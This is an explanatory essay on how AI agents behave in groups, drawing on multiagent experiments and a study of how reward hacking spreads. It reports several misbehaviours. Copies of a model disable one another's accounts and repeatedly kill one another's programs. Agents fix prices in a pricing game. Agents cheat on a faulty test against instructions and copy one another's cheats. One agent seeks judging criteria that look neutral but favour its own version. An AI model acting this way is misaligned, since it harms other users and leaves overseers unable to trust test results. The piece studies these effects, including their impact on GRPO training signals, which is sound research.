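Copies of one model do not always cooperate. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of the same Claude model each had to rewrite one shared program in a different programming language. None knew at first that the others existed. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down one another's programs.

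Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model and classified each episode's ending as force, passivity (all but one agent gave up), truce or no settlement. Most episodes with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. With the newer Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, although in some, one agent had first locked the others out.

The experiment's instructions put the agents in conflict, because the program could not end up in three languages at once. The experiment did not score the agents against one another, and an absolute reward for completing the assigned task would also have favoured obstruction. OpenAI's agents had compatible goals, because one agent could pass its test without making another fail. The two cases also involved different models and tasks, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of goals.

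Other experiments in Anthropic's account support the view that goals matter. In a pricing game, each agent tried to maximize its own profit, and agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Even without a channel, agents matched one another's prices. Like the fruit pickers who slowed down together, they gained by not competing. In another experiment, agents shared a system that could process only a limited number of jobs. Each agent kept submitting requests to get its own jobs through, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. So agents with absolute goals can also harm one another when they share a scarce resource.

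In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents settled their dispute by holding their own contest. They compared the program's performance in each language, and the losers gave up their assigned tasks. Before one contest, the agent working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It was trying to win a relative comparison by influencing how the versions would be judged, without making the others worse.

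### How cheating spreads

An agent may also copy what it sees others do, whether or not anyone asks it to. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents in total, counting an agent once for each round it took part in. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass every test. The instructions prohibited writing code just to satisfy that test and required agents to report a problem if they could not complete the task.

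In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone broke the rule. In a later one, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Of the agents who saw a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

The record gave agents both a method and a sign that the system would accept it. To separate the two, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. The rate of cheating fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated. Approval therefore made agents more likely to copy a cheat, but many copied one without it.

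Cheating could carry over to a new problem. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Part of this gap may come from differences between problems. Every agent in a network had the same problem, and nobody cheated on one of Vaid's two problems. The experiments with records are better evidence of copying, because Vaid controlled what each agent saw.

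Warnings from honest agents helped most when the system had not yet accepted the cheat. With one unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they saw no warning, 12 when they saw one and 2 when they saw two. When the record labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning. Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

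All of Vaid's agents used fixed models, and none earned a reward for helping or outscoring another. Their behaviour shows that cheating can spread through a group without any change in the reward. This may partly explain why so many of the July agents joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part.

### What copying does to the group average

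Suppose a policy gives answer X half the time and answer Y half the time, X earns 1 and Y earns 0. With two independent samples, subtracting the other sample's reward leaves an average update of +0.25 towards X, the same as under absolute reward. Now suppose the second sample copies the first with probability *q*. Whenever it does, both earn the same reward and both advantages are zero. The average update is therefore

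0.25 × (1 − *q*)

If the second sample copies half the time, the update is half as large, and if it always copies, the policy learns nothing. The first sample's choice now affects the reward that the algorithm subtracts from its own, so the group average is no longer a neutral baseline. With a fixed baseline of 0.5 from outside the group, the first sample's update would still average +0.25.

Copying also changes how strongly GRPO discourages honest answers. Suppose a group of eight works on a problem like Vaid's, where cheating earns 1 and an honest answer earns 0.

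| Samples that cheat | Advantage of each cheat | Advantage of each honest answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

An honest sample is penalized more heavily as more samples in its group copy the cheat, even though its own answer and reward stay the same. Each cheat is reinforced much less when seven of the eight samples cheat than when only one does. If all eight cheat, the policy gets no update from the group, so training neither reinforces the cheat nor removes it.

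Samples can be alike without breaking the independence condition. In one Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time chose the same name for a branch of their code. If each agent chose without seeing the others' names, the choices were still independent, just as throws of a loaded die are independent even if most come up six.

Notes from earlier runs do not necessarily break the condition either. If every sample in a group reads the same old notes and none can change them for the others, the notes are in effect part of the prompt. If only some samples find the notes, the comparison becomes noisier, but no sample has changed another's reward. Messages that duplicates exchange while they work do break the condition.

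Copying also makes a group's average less precise. If the rewards of any two samples have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is the variance of one reward multiplied by

(1 + (*G* − 1)ρ)/*G*

This formula also gives the share of genetic variation that lies between cages of related hens. With 64 samples and a correlation of 0.1, the average is only as precise as one from about nine independent samples. For a success rate of 50%, the standard error rises from about 6 percentage points to 17. An evaluator who treated the 64 results as independent would be far too confident in the measured success rate.
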